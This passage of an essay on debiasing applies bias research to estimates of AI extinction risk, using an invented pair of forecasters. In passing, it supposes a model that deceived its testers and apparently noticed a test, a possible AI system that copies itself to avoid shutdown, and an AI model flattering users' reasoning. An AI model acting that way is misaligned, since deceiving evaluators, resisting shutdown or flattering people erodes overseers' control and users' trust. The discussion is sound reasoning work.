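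Among students who had not yet been trained, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of those who had. Training therefore reduced the error by about a fifth, but most trained students still made it. Students chose their own training dates, which determined whether they trained before or after the case, so keener students might have trained first. However, the gap was larger, 73% to 48%, among students who trained within three days before or after the case, who were probably more alike.

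Evidence that training carries over to new subjects is scarce. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, found only twelve studies that had adequately tested whether the effects last or spread, and just one of them tested whether they spread to different tasks. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, combined 54 randomized trials with 10,941 participants. The average improvement was small but significant, according to a summary, *Can We Train Students' Brains to Be Less Biased?*

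Reading a list of biases is probably not enough. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) describes an experiment in which lessons in logic helped only when they included both abstract rules and examples to practice on. Someone who wants to reason better about AI should therefore practice on questions about AI.

### Two people run the checks

In an invented example, Ines works at a safety group and Walter builds AI systems for a bank. Each estimates the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 by multiplying three numbers: the chance that AI able to overpower humanity will exist, the chance that such AI would do so, and the chance that everyone would die as a result. Ines says 90%, 50% and 60%, which makes 27%. Walter says 40%, 5% and 20%, which makes 0.4%.

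Ines finds that she got her 50% estimate from a speaker at a workshop in her first month, and Walter finds that he got his 5% from a professor who thought the subject was silly. Learning this changes neither estimate, but both now know which number to examine first.

Next they consider the opposite by imagining the results switched. A year ago a model deceived its testers, and a later model passed the same test. Ines's second number was 40% before either result. She raised it to 45% after the failure, then to 50% after the pass because she decided that the model must have noticed the test. She sees that no result could have reassured her. If she counts a pass as much as a failure, her second number returns to 40% and her total is 21.6%. With specific evidence that the model had noticed the test, she could have ignored the pass and stayed at 45%, but she still couldn't have counted it as bad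 news.

Walter's figure had been 6%. He lowered it to 5% after the passed test but dismissed the failed one as artificial, though the same people had run both tests in the same way. If he counts both, his figure returns to 6% and his total is about 0.5%.

Each then writes the other's case. Walter rejects Ines's first draft because it skips from losing control of AI to everyone being dead, and she realizes that her own reasoning does too. She lowers her third number from 60% to 50%, which brings her total to 18%. Ines rejects Walter's draft because it describes one machine in one laboratory, while her worry concerns thousands of systems over several decades. He raises his second number to 10%, which raises his total to 0.8%.

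Ines and Walter have each logged twenty predictions of advances in AI. Ines gave hers an average probability of 70%, and thirteen (65%) came true, so she leaves her first number alone. Her accuracy on these predictions doesn't justify raising her other two numbers. Walter gave his an average of 30%, and twelve (60%) came true. He raises his first number from 40% to 60%, which makes his total 1.2%, and leaves his other two alone.

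They borrow the collaboration's crux about whether evaluators will find by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Walter thinks there is a 20% chance they will. If they do, his three estimates would be 80%, 40% and 20%, which multiply to 6.4%. If they don't, his estimates would be 55%, 5% and 20%, which multiply to about 0.55%. The average of the two results, weighted by how likely he thinks each outcome is, is 1.7%. His current figure of 1.2% is therefore too low by his own estimates, and he raises it.

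Ines gives the crux a 50% chance and says it would raise her estimate to 24%. She first writes that its absence would leave her at 18%, which can't be right, since the two outcomes would then average 21% and her current estimate is 18%. She works through her three numbers again and decides that several years of progress without such a system would lower the second from 40% to 27%, and her total to 12%. The average is then 18%, so she keeps her estimate for now, but she has committed to changing it later.

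| After this check | Ines | Walter |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 27% | 0.4% |
| History of the belief | 27% | 0.4% |
| Opposite and switched results | 21.6% | 0.5% |
| The other side's case | 18% | 0.8% |
| Forecasting log | 18% | 1.2% |
| Crux | 18% | 1.7% |
| Expected later worry | 18% | 1.7% |
| Outside critics | 18% | 1.7% |

Carlsmith's question doesn't change either one's view. Walter expects to be more worried when he sees such a system, but he has just allowed for that. Ines already expects very powerful AI, so she wouldn't be surprised to see it.

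An outside critic then asks why Ines's third number is 50% and Walter's is 20%, and neither has a good answer. Ines thinks anything from 20% to 80% would be defensible, which gives her a range of about 7% to 29%. Walter thinks anything from 5% to 60% would be, which gives him about 0.4% to 5%. They should report these wider ranges, but the critic has given them no reason to raise or lower their estimates. Each also receives praise from an AI model for excellent reasoning, and both ignore it.

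Ines and Walter end up closer together because the mistakes invented for them all favored their own side. Real mistakes can also favor the other side, so a worried researcher who had lowered her estimate to sound respectable should end with a higher one. Participants in the 2023 collaboration did much of this checking and barely converged.

### Correcting twice, and settling in the middle

Ines should cut her estimate again for her friends' worry only if she finds an effect she hasn't already corrected. Her friends probably influenced both the 50% she borrowed and her suspicious reading of the test, and she has corrected those. Halving her estimate to 9% because all her friends are worried would probably count their influence twice. Walter would make the same mistake if he raised his figure once for the crux and again for the worry he expects to feel.

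People who know that something has influenced them can easily overcorrect. In *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast*, Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) had people do a task that brought certain traits to mind, then judge a man whose behavior had good and bad sides. People judged him more in line with those traits if they weren't reminded of the task, but less in line with them if they were, as though they had overcorrected for the task's influence.

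A figure between two people's estimates isn't necessarily free of bias either, and there is more than one way to calculate it. The ordinary average of 27% and 0.4% is 13.7%. The geometric mean, which is as many times larger than the lower estimate as it is smaller than the higher one, is 3.3%. If a third person estimates one in a million, the ordinary average drops to about 9% and the geometric mean to 0.1%, although nobody has learned anything about AI.

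Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy in the 2022 tournament, which supports consulting many forecasters who worked separately, but not splitting the difference with whoever happens to be present. Considering the opposite may make splitting the difference more tempting, since Axt and To suggest that it works partly by making people less certain, and an uncertain person may find a moderate number comfortable. Moderate figures also bring social rewards because they rarely offend anyone. If Walter had gone straight from 0.4% to 5% because it sounded balanced, he would have multiplied his estimate by more than twelve without any evidence.
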